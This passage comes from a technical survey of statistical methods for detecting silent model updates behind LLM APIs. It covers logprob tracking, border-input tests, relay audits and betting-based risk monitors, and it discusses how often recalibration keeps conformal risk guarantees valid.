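If nothing has changed, the 20 responses are exchangeable, so the real split is no more likely than a shuffled one to give an extreme S, and the chance of a false alarm is at most about 5%. Conformal risk control also needs exchangeability, but for losses on live requests rather than responses to the test prompts.

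Power is the probability that the test detects a real change. The customer sets the false alarm rate directly, but power depends on the size of the change, the number of responses and the choice of S.

More frequent testing produces more false alarms. A customer who tests every hour at the 0.05 level should expect 438 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. Reducing that to one a year requires a level of about 0.0001, which takes at least 10,000 shuffles per test.

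*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence over time instead. Every few hours, its system sends 800 short requests, turns the responses into vectors, and runs a permutation test against a baseline set. It then combines the results using e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. If each e-value is valid given everything before it, their running product has at most a 5% chance of *ever* exceeding 20 without a change. Every comparison uses the same baseline, so an unrepresentative baseline makes all the later sets look different, and the method of combining the results has to allow for this.

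In controlled trials, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and 8-bit quantization at the first hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole responses. They define the similarity of two responses to the same prompt as the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, an estimate of a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

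(average similarity within the first group) + (average similarity within the second group) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups).

If the groups come from the same model, the three averages agree apart from chance and the result is close to zero.

The main experiments used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about ten responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At the 0.05 significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

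Many APIs return text without token boundaries, so the customer has to compare characters, which weakens the test. It still detected every swap between unrelated models, but its power was only 75% for swaps between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

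### Log probability tracking

The method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only one token of output. The customer sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the logprobs that come back with it, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages. If token i has an average logprob of aᵢ before the date and bᵢ after it, and m different tokens appear in total, the statistic is

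S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m.

If a token is missing from one of the lists, it gets the lowest logprob in that list, since its real value can't be higher. With two tokens whose average logprobs move from −0.2 to −0.3 and from −2.0 to −1.7, S is the mean absolute change, (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. A permutation test turns S into a p-value.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model, ranging from barely altered to ruined. It uses four methods: ordinary fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, LoRA fine-tuning (which needs fewer resources and changes the weights far less), setting a share of the weights to zero, and adding random noise. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. They tested each variant against its original 1,000 times, and each original against itself 1,000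 times, with ten responses per prompt on each side.

They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test on a changed model gives a larger S than a test on an unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
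| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so logprobs may not be much more sensitive than exam questions overall, but the two methods certainly differ in cost. Logprob tracking was also far better at finding the smallest changes. It reliably detected a model with about one in a thousand weights set to zero, while the algebra questions needed one in sixteen weights set to zero and model equality testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA.

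The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and, based on the token counts, one request per prompt per hour, so collecting ten new responses to a prompt takes ten hours. The AUC averages over every false alarm rate, including rates far too high for hourly monitoring. A method with an AUC of 0.915 might still detect few updates at a false alarm rate of 0.0001.

The method's main limitation is that it needs logprobs. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also add restrictions later. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. At the same prices, that would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70. This is still very little, but monitoring becomes impossible if a provider stops returning logprobs altogether.

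### The field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Each window spans a full day, so the daily rise and fall in traffic affects both windows about equally. They used this rule instead of the permutation p-value, which at the 0.05 level could have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms over the study's 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons.

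There were 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, or about one every 14 months for each endpoint. The yearly rate per endpoint was 2.2 at Fireworks, 0.9 at Nebius and 0.4 at xAI. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability.

No provider confirmed any of these changes, so nobody knows how many were real or how many the rule missed. At least one looks harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Comparing adjacent days is a poor way to detect a slow rollout, because each day differs only slightly from the last. A customer with a calibrated threshold would do better to compare each day with a fixed baseline from the calibration date.

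The study flagged nothing at OpenAI, where it followed 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if the endpoints changed independently and the rule caught every change, a rate of 0.4 changes per endpoint per year would produce no alarms about 6% of the time. Changes at one provider are unlikely to be independent, which weakens the evidence further.

### Prompts on which two tokens are almost tied

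*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity without logprobs. B3IT relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

At a temperature near zero, a model almost always returns its top token. If one token is clearly ahead, a small change to the weights doesn't change the output. If two tokens are tied, the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other, and even the smallest change to the weights can break the tie. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change goes to zero when one token is clearly ahead. It also proves that when two tokens are tied, the ratio goes to infinity for almost every direction in which the weights might move.

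To find border inputs, a customer using B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one output. Exact ties should never occur in theory, but rounding and server noise make them common. With up to 2,000 prompts, the researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. B3IT then samples each border input 50 times for reference and a few more times at each check.

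The simplest version of the test declares a change if any token appears in one set of responses and not in the other. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and the customer takes 50 reference responses and 3 new ones. If an update breaks the tie so that the model always returns one of the tokens, the test misses the change only if all 50 reference responses were that same token, which has a probability of at most 1 in 2⁵⁰. But an unchanged model returns the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, which almost always causes a false alarm. With ten new responses, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.2%.

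The experiments still used three new responses per input, but averaged the total variation distance over five border inputs. On an extended TinyChange benchmark with nine models, this gave an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best alternative that uses only text, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67. The $2.20 covers 15 responses an hour, or about $0.15 a year for each hourly response, which is close to the $0.14 that logprob tracking costs for one response an hour.

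The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified 8 lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry in which Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. They counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, to rule out passing fluctuations. A deployed system that followed this rule would serve four days of traffic before confirming a change. B3IT fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the customer never sees the first token. After a change, the customer may have to search for new border inputs, because the old ones often no longer produce ties.

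### Tests that require the model's weights

A customer who uses an open-weight model through a third-party host can compare the endpoint with a local copy, even without earlier responses from the endpoint. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the API once and generate 100 responses locally. For each token in a response, they find its position in the local model's list of tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The response's score is the average logarithm of these positions. Then they rank the API response's score among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks over 100 prompts should be uniformly distributed. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from a uniform distribution.

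Zhu and colleagues mixed a growing share of responses from an altered model into the API's traffic and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 1. A test that detects nothing scores about 0.05, its false alarm rate. For 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and model equality testing scored between 0.21 and 0.63. For 8-bit versions, neither test scored above 0.16.

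In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are too strict for real providers, who choose temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts without documenting them. When they recalibrated the rank test and model equality testing to tolerate all these settings, neither had any power against an endpoint that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. Their method fits a single temperature to the whole batch, then counts the responses that still look atypical. Its power against the same 10% substitution was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases, with false alarm rates below 7% on 26 ordinary endpoints.

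That tolerance makes sense for a customer who suspects fraud, but it is a drawback for one with a calibrated threshold, because a new temperature or system prompt can raise the risk as much as a new model can. Comparing an endpoint with its own past outputs avoids this problem because the baseline already includes the provider's usual settings. The zero power in this experiment therefore doesn't apply to a before-and-after test. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) similarly distinguishes substitution from cases where an endpoint's behavior changes although the provider considers the model unchanged.

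### Text statistics and multiple-choice probes

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduce each response to text features such as its word count, its sentiment or how predictable it is to the small model GPT-2. They compare the distributions of one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the test on predictability distinguished every pair of OpenAI models they compared.

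The same test missed a change in which a new model wrote 1% of the texts. The gap between the old and new models was 0.365, so replacing 1% of the texts moves the distribution by at most about 0.004. With 22,000 texts per side, a gap has to exceed roughly 0.013 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the new model would have to write more than about 3.6% of the texts. Dima and colleagues did detect a difference of four percentage points. Missing small changes matters most for strict targets, such as a risk of 0.01.

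*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) audits relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to other providers. The audit gets more information from far fewer requests by restricting the possible responses. Each of its five probes asks the model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models don't choose evenly, and different models favor different options. For each probe, a chi-squared test compares the counts from 50 new responses with those from 1,000 stored ones. The audit then combines the five p-values in a way that lets one very small value dominate.

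Miao and colleagues tested every ordered pair of 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that even models from the same family were clearly separated. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to collect the stored responses. Every test was a complete swap between differently named models, so the results don't show how well the probes would detect a light fine-tune under the same name.

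The table sets out what each test needs and its main result. The measures in the last column are not comparable with one another.

| Test | Access needed | New requests per test | Reported cost | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 250 | Under $1 per audit | Median power 77.4% |
| Log probability tracking | Logprobs | 10 | $0.14 a year | AUC 0.915 |
| B3IT | First output token at temperature zero | 15 | $2.20 a year | AUC 0.90 |
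| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100 | Not given | Average power 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit versions |
| Text statistics | Text | Up to 22,000 | Not given | Detects a 4-point change in the mix but not a 1-point change |
| Multiple-choice probes | Text | 250 | $0.003–0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct for four models |

### From equal outputs to equal risk

The risk at threshold λ is an average over prompts and responses:

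R(λ) = Σₓ π(x) Σᵧ P(y | x) · ℓ(λ, x, y).

Here π(x) is the share of live requests with prompt x, and P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to that prompt, where y includes everything used to compute the confidence score. The last factor, ℓ, is the expected loss for that prompt and response. If the judge stays the same and the right answer depends only on the prompt, an update can change only P.

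If the new model has the same P(y | x) for every prompt in live traffic, R(λ) is therefore the same at every threshold. With independent requests drawn from the same traffic as the calibration questions, the guarantee then holds as if the update had never happened. If the new model has different probabilities Q(y | x), the risk at any threshold changes by at most

B · Σₓ π(x) · TV(P(· | x), Q(· | x)).

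This is the direct bound from an earlier section, with the distance measured on responses. To use it, the customer would need the average distance over live prompts, which none of the tests above measures.

### What a test can miss

A test that finds no difference doesn't rule out a change on prompts it didn't use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the evaluated samples and does not certify faithful serving. New weights usually alter the response to every prompt, including "x", but a safety filter might react only to questions about chip design. Random live prompts are better than "x" for finding such a filter, but the customer needs many of them. If an update affects 1% of prompts, a test with 25 random prompts has a 78% chance of including none that are affected. For a 95% chance of including at least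 one, the customer needs 299.

A fault that affects requests at random is also hard to catch while it affects few of them. When Anthropic's routing fault began in August 2025, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, if each request is routed independently, ten test requests have a 92% chance of all reaching the right servers.

### What an alarm means

The most sensitive tests have the opposite problem of flagging changes that don't affect the loss. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged one Mistral endpoint every time, while the rank test almost never did. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each response, and when the researchers restored it, the detection rate of model equality testing fell to 21%. Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched to different hardware after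 a machine failed. This is one of the few confirmed alarms in this literature, and it is unknown whether the switch made any answers worse. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 raised an alarm, so a customer who recalibrated after each alarm would have had to label new data after nearly every check.

A test can also reject when the underlying model is the same but its settings have changed. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, even neutral system prompts or slightly different sampling settings often led to rejection for some models. These alarms are harder to dismiss because the responses did change.

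An alarm also puts no upper limit on the total variation distance over live prompts. A tiny p-value can come from a large change or from a small one measured precisely. Border inputs are designed to be much more sensitive to updates than ordinary prompts are. If an update breaks a tie between two tokens, the distance on that prompt is 0.5, while the responses to ordinary prompts might hardly change.

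The MMD also measures how large a difference is, but this measure is only loosely related to the error rate. Gao and colleagues compared it with the difference in accuracy on a programming benchmark and found a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392). In several cases the MMD was large but the difference in accuracy was small, often because both versions failed most of the tasks in different ways.

Multiple-choice probes come closest to producing a usable number, but only when the provider sends a fixed share of requests to a known second model. The response counts can then be used to estimate that share, and the total variation distance can't exceed it. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, with an even split between the two models, the typical error of the estimate was 0.061 with 50 responses per probe and 0.030 with 200. The estimate applies to live traffic only if the router handles test prompts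 like any others. It is also too rough for a 10% risk target, because an error of 0.03 in the share could translate into three percentage points of risk.

### Testing the confidence scores

A customer can test more directly for changes that affect the risk by replacing the special prompts with the calibration questions, which resemble live traffic, and comparing confidence scores instead of wording. This still requires no new labels. The test would detect the overconfident model from earlier sections after a handful of questions, because all its scores lie above the old range. Harmless rewording usually wouldn't change the scores.

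The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't reliably detect small updates. The earlier example of an update that replaces 1% of responses with confidently wrong answers moves the distribution of scores by at most 0.01, and the test would need about 37,000 scores in each sample for a gap of that size to be significant. With 199 questions, the gap has to be about 0.14. Scores also can't show that a model is as confident as before but wrong more often. Detecting that requires labelled losses, which the next section covers.

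For these reasons, Chauvin and colleagues present logprob tracking as a cheap first alert that leads to a fuller investigation. In a calibrated system, the customer could respond to the alert by rerunning and relabeling the calibration questions.

### What the provider could supply

A provider could make much of this testing unnecessary, most simply with the backend identifier described earlier. If customers can trust the provider to update the identifier whenever the serving system changes, they can date a change immediately.

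Verifiable inference lets users check which model produced a response instead of trusting the provider. The provider commits to a particular model, usually by publishing a short code computed from it, and then supplies a proof that this model produced a given response. Early methods were too slow for everyday use. According to *From Models to Services*, zkLLM takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In TOPLOC, a lighter scheme, the provider commits to compact hashes of the model's intermediate calculations. A verifier can use these to detect a change of model, prompt or precision while tolerating ordinary numerical noise.

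Newer schemes need much less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only a few randomly chosen parts, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for LLaMA2, its proofs add 0.97% to the provider's computing time and 0.12% to the customer's.

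Closed models are harder, because the proof must not reveal the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a provider would have to commit to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, all tied to the published model ID. Anyone could then check a response on an ordinary processor without learning the model's size or structure. Such a proof would cover changes that a pinned model name doesn't cover today, including a new hidden prompt or sampling rule.

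With a valid proof for every response, a customer would know, within a small tolerance, that the responses still come from the model that answered the calibration questions. The tolerance is there because *FlashProve-Next* allows a limited share of tokens to break the sampling rule. If that limit were 1%, a 500-token response could contain five such tokens, and one of them could be the final "yes" or "no". When the provider openly moves to a new model ID, the proof ensures that the customer finds out, but it can't keep the old calibration valid.

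## Monitoring the loss and recalibrating

Unlike tests on unlabelled outputs, labelled losses from live requests show directly whether the risk at λ̂ has risen. The simplest monitor would recompute the error rate every day and raise an alarm when it exceeds a limit. But repeated checks make false alarms more likely here too, so the monitor has to correct for the number of checks.

### Testing by betting

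Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each labelled request that the risk is above a tolerated level r. A loss of L multiplies the wealth by

1 + b(L − r),

where b is the size of the bet, from 0 up to 1/r. The customer must fix b before seeing the loss. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

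If the risk of every request, given everything before it, is at most r, then L − r is zero or negative on average, and no betting scheme can make the wealth grow on average. If δ = 0.05 and the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average final wealth is at most 1, so at most one run in twenty can reach 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 0.05, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often the customer looks. The argument requires bounded losses but not exchangeability or independence.

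With r = 0.10 and b = 1.11 in the running example, a displayed error doubles the wealth, and any other request reduces it by a ninth. Five displayed errors in a row would set off the alarm, and it takes about six requests without a displayed error to cancel the effect of one.

Rolling risk control, described in the section on online updates, accumulates the same differences between loss and target as the monitor, but uses them to move the threshold. A customer who uses both should run the monitor on the loss at a fixed threshold, because the moving threshold would hide a rise in the loss.

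Timans and colleagues tested the monitor with r = δ = 0.1. In one experiment, a system had to flag outliers among images as the share of outliers rose in steps. They monitored many thresholds in parallel and measured the average delay between a threshold's risk passing 0.1 and the alarm. They compared the monitor with a simpler one that raised an alarm whenever the plain average of the last 50 losses passed 0.1.

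| Monitor | Average delay (steps) | Thresholds with a false alarm rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77 | 71% |
| Betting | 349 | 0% |
| Betting, with gains added instead of multiplied | 444 | 0% |
| Betting, with an older formula for the wealth | 833 | 0% |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in 50 trials, so it was more cautious than its guarantee required. In experiments on satellite images and ship engines, it was also the fastest of the three methods that had a guarantee. When every image suddenly became an outlier, the average delay was about 90 steps, but most of that came from a 100-step warm-up during which the monitor could not raise an alarm. In all these experiments, the data changed while the model stayed the same. This matters little for the guarantee, because the monitor uses only the losses.

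### How long detection takes

If the risk rises from r to a higher value q, and the loss is always 0 or 1, the best bet is b = (q − r)/(r(1 − r)). A displayed error then multiplies the wealth by q/r, and any other request multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − r). The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

q·log(q/r) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − r))

per labelled request. For a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 this is 0.0444, and the logarithm has to reach log 20, or 3.00, so the alarm takes about 68 labelled requests. A rise to 0.12 takes about 1,425. (The last error usually carries the wealth past 20, which adds slightly to these figures.)

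For a customer who labels a random one in twenty requests, the delay is twenty times as long. The table assumes δ = 0.05 and a wealth of 1 when the model is updated.

| Risk after the update | Labelled requests | All requests, one in twenty labelled | Extra displayed errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,425 | 28,500 | 570 |
| 0.15 | 245 | 4,900 | 245 |
| 0.20 | 68 | 1,360 | 136 |
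| 0.30 | 20 | 400 | 80 |

A small rise does more total damage before the alarm than a large one, because it takes so much longer to detect.

These are best cases, since nobody knows the new risk in advance. A gambler who bets for a rise to 0.20 when the risk has risen only to 0.12 loses wealth on average and may never raise the alarm. Splitting the initial wealth equally between the two bets is safer, and detection then takes about 84 labelled requests for a rise to 0.20 and 1,755 for a rise to 0.12. Timans and colleagues instead set each bet from the average and variance of past losses. Even with the correct average and variance, their approximate formula bets less than the optimum in this example, and detecting a rise to 0.20 takes about 82 labelled requests.

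The gambler also loses wealth while nothing is wrong. If the monitor bets on a rise to 0.20 and the risk stays at exactly 0.10 for 1,000 labelled requests before the update, winning back the lost wealth takes about 826 more labelled requests, on top of the 68. The delay bound of Timans and colleagues also gets worse the later the update comes. Their formula reduces the problem by setting the bet to zero while the average loss is below r, and a sliding window makes the bets respond to recent losses.

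Another remedy is to hold back some of the initial wealth for later bets. If a new gambler starts at every labelled request k with a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the initial wealth, the shares add up to 1, so the false alarm limit still holds. If the loss rises to 0.20 after 1,000 requests, detecting the rise takes about 380 labelled requests instead of 894.

### Alarms without an update

An alarm at r = α is evidence that the risk at λ̂ exceeds α. It doesn't prove that the provider changed the model, because about 47% of customers with 199 calibration examples start with a true risk above 0.10 by chance in calibration. Timans and colleagues prove that a risk that stays above r will eventually set off the alarm, so nearly half of these customers would eventually get a correct alarm even if their provider never changed anything.

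Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, avoid this by testing against a higher level, called the allowance. They compute it from the Beta distribution so that the threshold's true risk exceeds it for only a small share of calibration sets. In the running example, the true risk exceeds an allowance of 0.137 for about one calibration set in twenty. With δ = 0.05 for the betting, the chance of an alarm without an update is then at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

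With the allowance, the monitor needs about 200 labelled requests instead of 68 to detect a rise to 0.20, and it isn't designed to detect a rise to 0.12. A larger calibration set brings the allowance closer to α.

Dubey and Huo designed the method for a question-answering service whose operator often replaces the model or the documents it searches. One wealth process runs through all the replacements without a reset, and each new calibration uses up part of a fixed error budget. Without such a budget, 100 calibrations with a 5% chance of error each would have a 99.4% chance of at least one error. In tests that replayed the scores of a small Qwen model, all 210 streams with a harmful shift set off the alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 harmless or unchanged streams did.

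The allowance assumes that scores keep the same distribution between calibrations, which a silent update can violate. Alarms remain as trustworthy as before, because the false alarm limit still holds if the risk is below the allowance after the update, and an alarm is correct if the risk is above it. But the monitor can miss harmful changes. When one part of the system changed without a new calibration, the monitor detected 57% of the harmful changes and raised an alarm on 0.04% of the harmless ones.

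### Adding a judge's labels

Sequential monitoring of this kind goes back to *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, who wanted alarms for harmful shifts but not for benign ones. Their method tests the average risk since deployment instead of the current risk, so it is slow to detect a rise after a long stable period. If the risk is 0.10 for 10,000 requests and then rises to 0.20, the average passes 0.12 only after another 2,500 requests.

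*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to use a few true labels and many labels from another model, the judge. The extended method averages the judge-assigned losses on the requests without true labels, then adds the average amount by which the true loss exceeds the judge-assigned loss on the requests with true labels. If the judge marks errors in 6% of the requests without true labels, and the true error rate on the others is four points above the judge's, the estimate is 10%.

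A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because the correction removes the judge's average error. The estimate also stays unbiased after a silent update to the judge, as long as the same version of the judge labels both groups of requests, those with true labels and those without, and the customer chooses at random which requests get true labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model answering exam and commonsense questions, with one true label and 15 model labels per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. This is a modest improvement, since it avoids only about 30 of the 250 true labels otherwise needed after the risk passed the limit. A better judge helped. In a comparison of judges, the alarm came at step 450 on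 average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model. The total false alarm limit was also lenient, at 0.25.

### Monitoring without any labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use no live labels in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input, and flag inputs with a high predicted error. On labelled calibration data, they measure how often a flagged input had a low error. They then track the share of flagged inputs in live traffic.

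Suppose the second model flags 12% of calibration requests, and 4% of all calibration requests are flagged but answered correctly. If the flagged share later rises to 25%, at least 21% of live requests must have been answered incorrectly, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the share of requests flagged but answered correctly is no higher in live traffic, on average so far, than during calibration. The customer can't check this assumption without live labels.

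The method worked fairly well on tabular data, even though its error predictions were poor. On artificial shifts, it detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

A silent update would not change the share of requests the second model flags, however many more answers are wrong. That model takes only the prompt as input, and an update doesn't change the prompts. If it also took the response and its confidence as input, the flagged share would change with an update, but not reliably in the right direction. The overconfident model from earlier sections reports higher confidence in every answer, so a predictor that relies on confidence would flag fewer requests even though the risk had tripled.

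### Weighted conformal martingales

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets on ranks instead of losses. The method scores how badly each labelled request's prediction fits the true answer, then ranks that score among the calibration scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler betting on ranks can't expect to gain. If the method raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches c times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c.

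Because shifts in the inputs alone also change the ranks, WATCH weights the calibration scores by estimated likelihood ratios, which lets it adapt to mild shifts without an alarm. The false alarm limit then depends on three assumptions:

- The distribution of the label given the input hasn't changed.
- The estimated likelihood ratios are correct.
- Each new example may depend on which examples came before it, but not on their order.

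The first four versions of the paper omitted the third assumption. Prinster and colleagues added it after a review of the theory with Claude Opus 5 exposed a gap in the proof.

A second monitor tracks only the inputs, which helps identify the cause of an alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct. If only the main monitor does, the relation between input and label has probably changed. A silent update would set off only the main monitor, since the prompts stay the same. The customer could then rule out the prompts as the cause, but could not tell whether the model or the correct answers had changed.

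On three tabular datasets with harmful shifts, WATCH needed between 116 and 190 examples on average to raise an alarm, while the betting method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed between 537 and 803. The comparison somewhat overstates WATCH's advantage, because WATCH reacts to *any* change in the scores, including an improvement. Dubey and Huo tested the unweighted version of WATCH on three score changes that left every error unchanged. The unweighted version raised alarms in 14% to 97% of the streams, while their own monitor did so in 0.3%. A customer who wants to know whether the proof still applies might prefer WATCH, but one who wants to know whether users are seeing more errors should apply a betting method to the losses.

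### Recalibrating and reusing labels

Monitoring can give a warning, as Bista and colleagues note, but it doesn't restore validity. To restore it, the customer has to recalibrate on the new model. Dubey and Huo tested this by replacing a Qwen model with a smaller one, using a target miss rate of 0.10. The threshold set from the old model's scores gave a miss rate of 0.164, and a freshly calibrated threshold gave 0.099.

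How much work recalibration takes depends on what the labels describe. If they are true answers, such as an answer key or unit tests, the customer can rerun the old prompts and reuse the labels, as after a snapshot is retired. If they are judgements of particular responses, such as a doctor's opinion of a summary, the customer needs new judgements for every response that isn't word for word the same as before.

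Rerunning old prompts is valid if they still resemble live traffic and the new model was developed independently of them. It isn't valid if the customer has since tuned the system's instructions on those prompts, or if the prompts have leaked into the new model's training data, because the model will then probably do better on them than on live requests. Bista and colleagues recommend a fresh set of examples each time. They also tell users to freeze the new model before calibrating, which a customer of a hosted model can't do.

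The new guarantee holds only until the next update, which could happen during the calibration run. Running a small output test before and after the run would catch many updates that happen during it.

An answer key also makes monitoring faster. A customer with 2,000 spare labelled questions could send the model 20 unused ones every day and bet on the losses. This would detect a rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.20 in about three and a half days, without labelling any live traffic, and the questions would last 100 days.

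### What a recalibration schedule guarantees

A customer can also recalibrate at fixed intervals without waiting for an alarm. Let p be the probability that at least one update occurs between the last calibration and the next request. Suppose the timing of updates is independent of the calibration data and the request.

1. If no update falls in between, which has probability 1 − p, Theorem 1 applies and the expected loss is at most α.
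2. If an update does fall in between, the expected loss is at most B, because no loss can exceed B.
3. The overall risk is therefore at most (1 − p)α + pB, which equals α + (B − α)p.

The probability p is at most the expected number of updates since the last calibration. If requests arrive evenly, the average request comes half an interval after a calibration. The field study in the previous section found an average of 0.86 updates a year. At that rate, with daily recalibration, p averages at most 0.86/(2 × 365), or about 0.0012. For α = 0.10 and B = 1, the average excess is at most 0.9 × 0.0012, or about 0.001.

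| Recalibration | Average excess, 0.86 updates a year | Excess just before recalibrating, 0.86 updates a year | Average excess, 2.2 updates a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Weekly | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Monthly | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Quarterly | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The last column uses the rate for Fireworks, the provider with the most suspected changes per endpoint in that study.

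The bound assumes that every update is as bad as possible. If each update raises the risk only from 0.10 to 0.30, the average excess with monthly recalibration is at most 0.007. A customer can bring the average risk back to 0.10 by calibrating at the stricter level (α − p)/(1 − p). In the running example, this reduces the number of permitted errors from 19 to 18 with daily recalibration and to 12 with monthly recalibration.

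The update rate is the weakest input, because it counts suspected changes that no provider confirmed. The halving assumes that updates are equally likely at any point in the interval. If a provider always released updates just after the customer recalibrated, the average excess could be twice as large. The independence assumption could fail if, for example, the provider released a fix for the same faults that appeared in the calibration run.

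Frequent recalibration is practical only when grading is automatic. Rerunning 199 questions every day takes about 73,000 requests a year, or about 800,000 if computing the confidence score takes eleven responses per question. Reusing the same questions also preserves some of the sampling error from the original calibration, so a threshold that was too low in January may still be too low in June. Drawing new questions each time would average this error out.

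Even with daily recalibration, requests made just after an update have no protection until the next recalibration. The excess of 0.001 is an average over a year, and for most of that year the model hasn't changed since the last calibration. If the overconfident model arrives at noon and the customer recalibrates at midnight, the risk is 0.30 for those twelve hours. With 1,000 requests a day, users see about 150 wrong answers in that time instead of 50.

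A monitor that labels one request in twenty would react to this update after about 400 requests, only slightly sooner. For a rise to 0.12, it would need about four weeks, while the daily schedule would correct the threshold by the next morning. The schedule is therefore the better defence against small changes when there is an answer key. If people have to judge the responses, the monitor needs at most 50 judgements a day, compared with 199 for daily recalibration.
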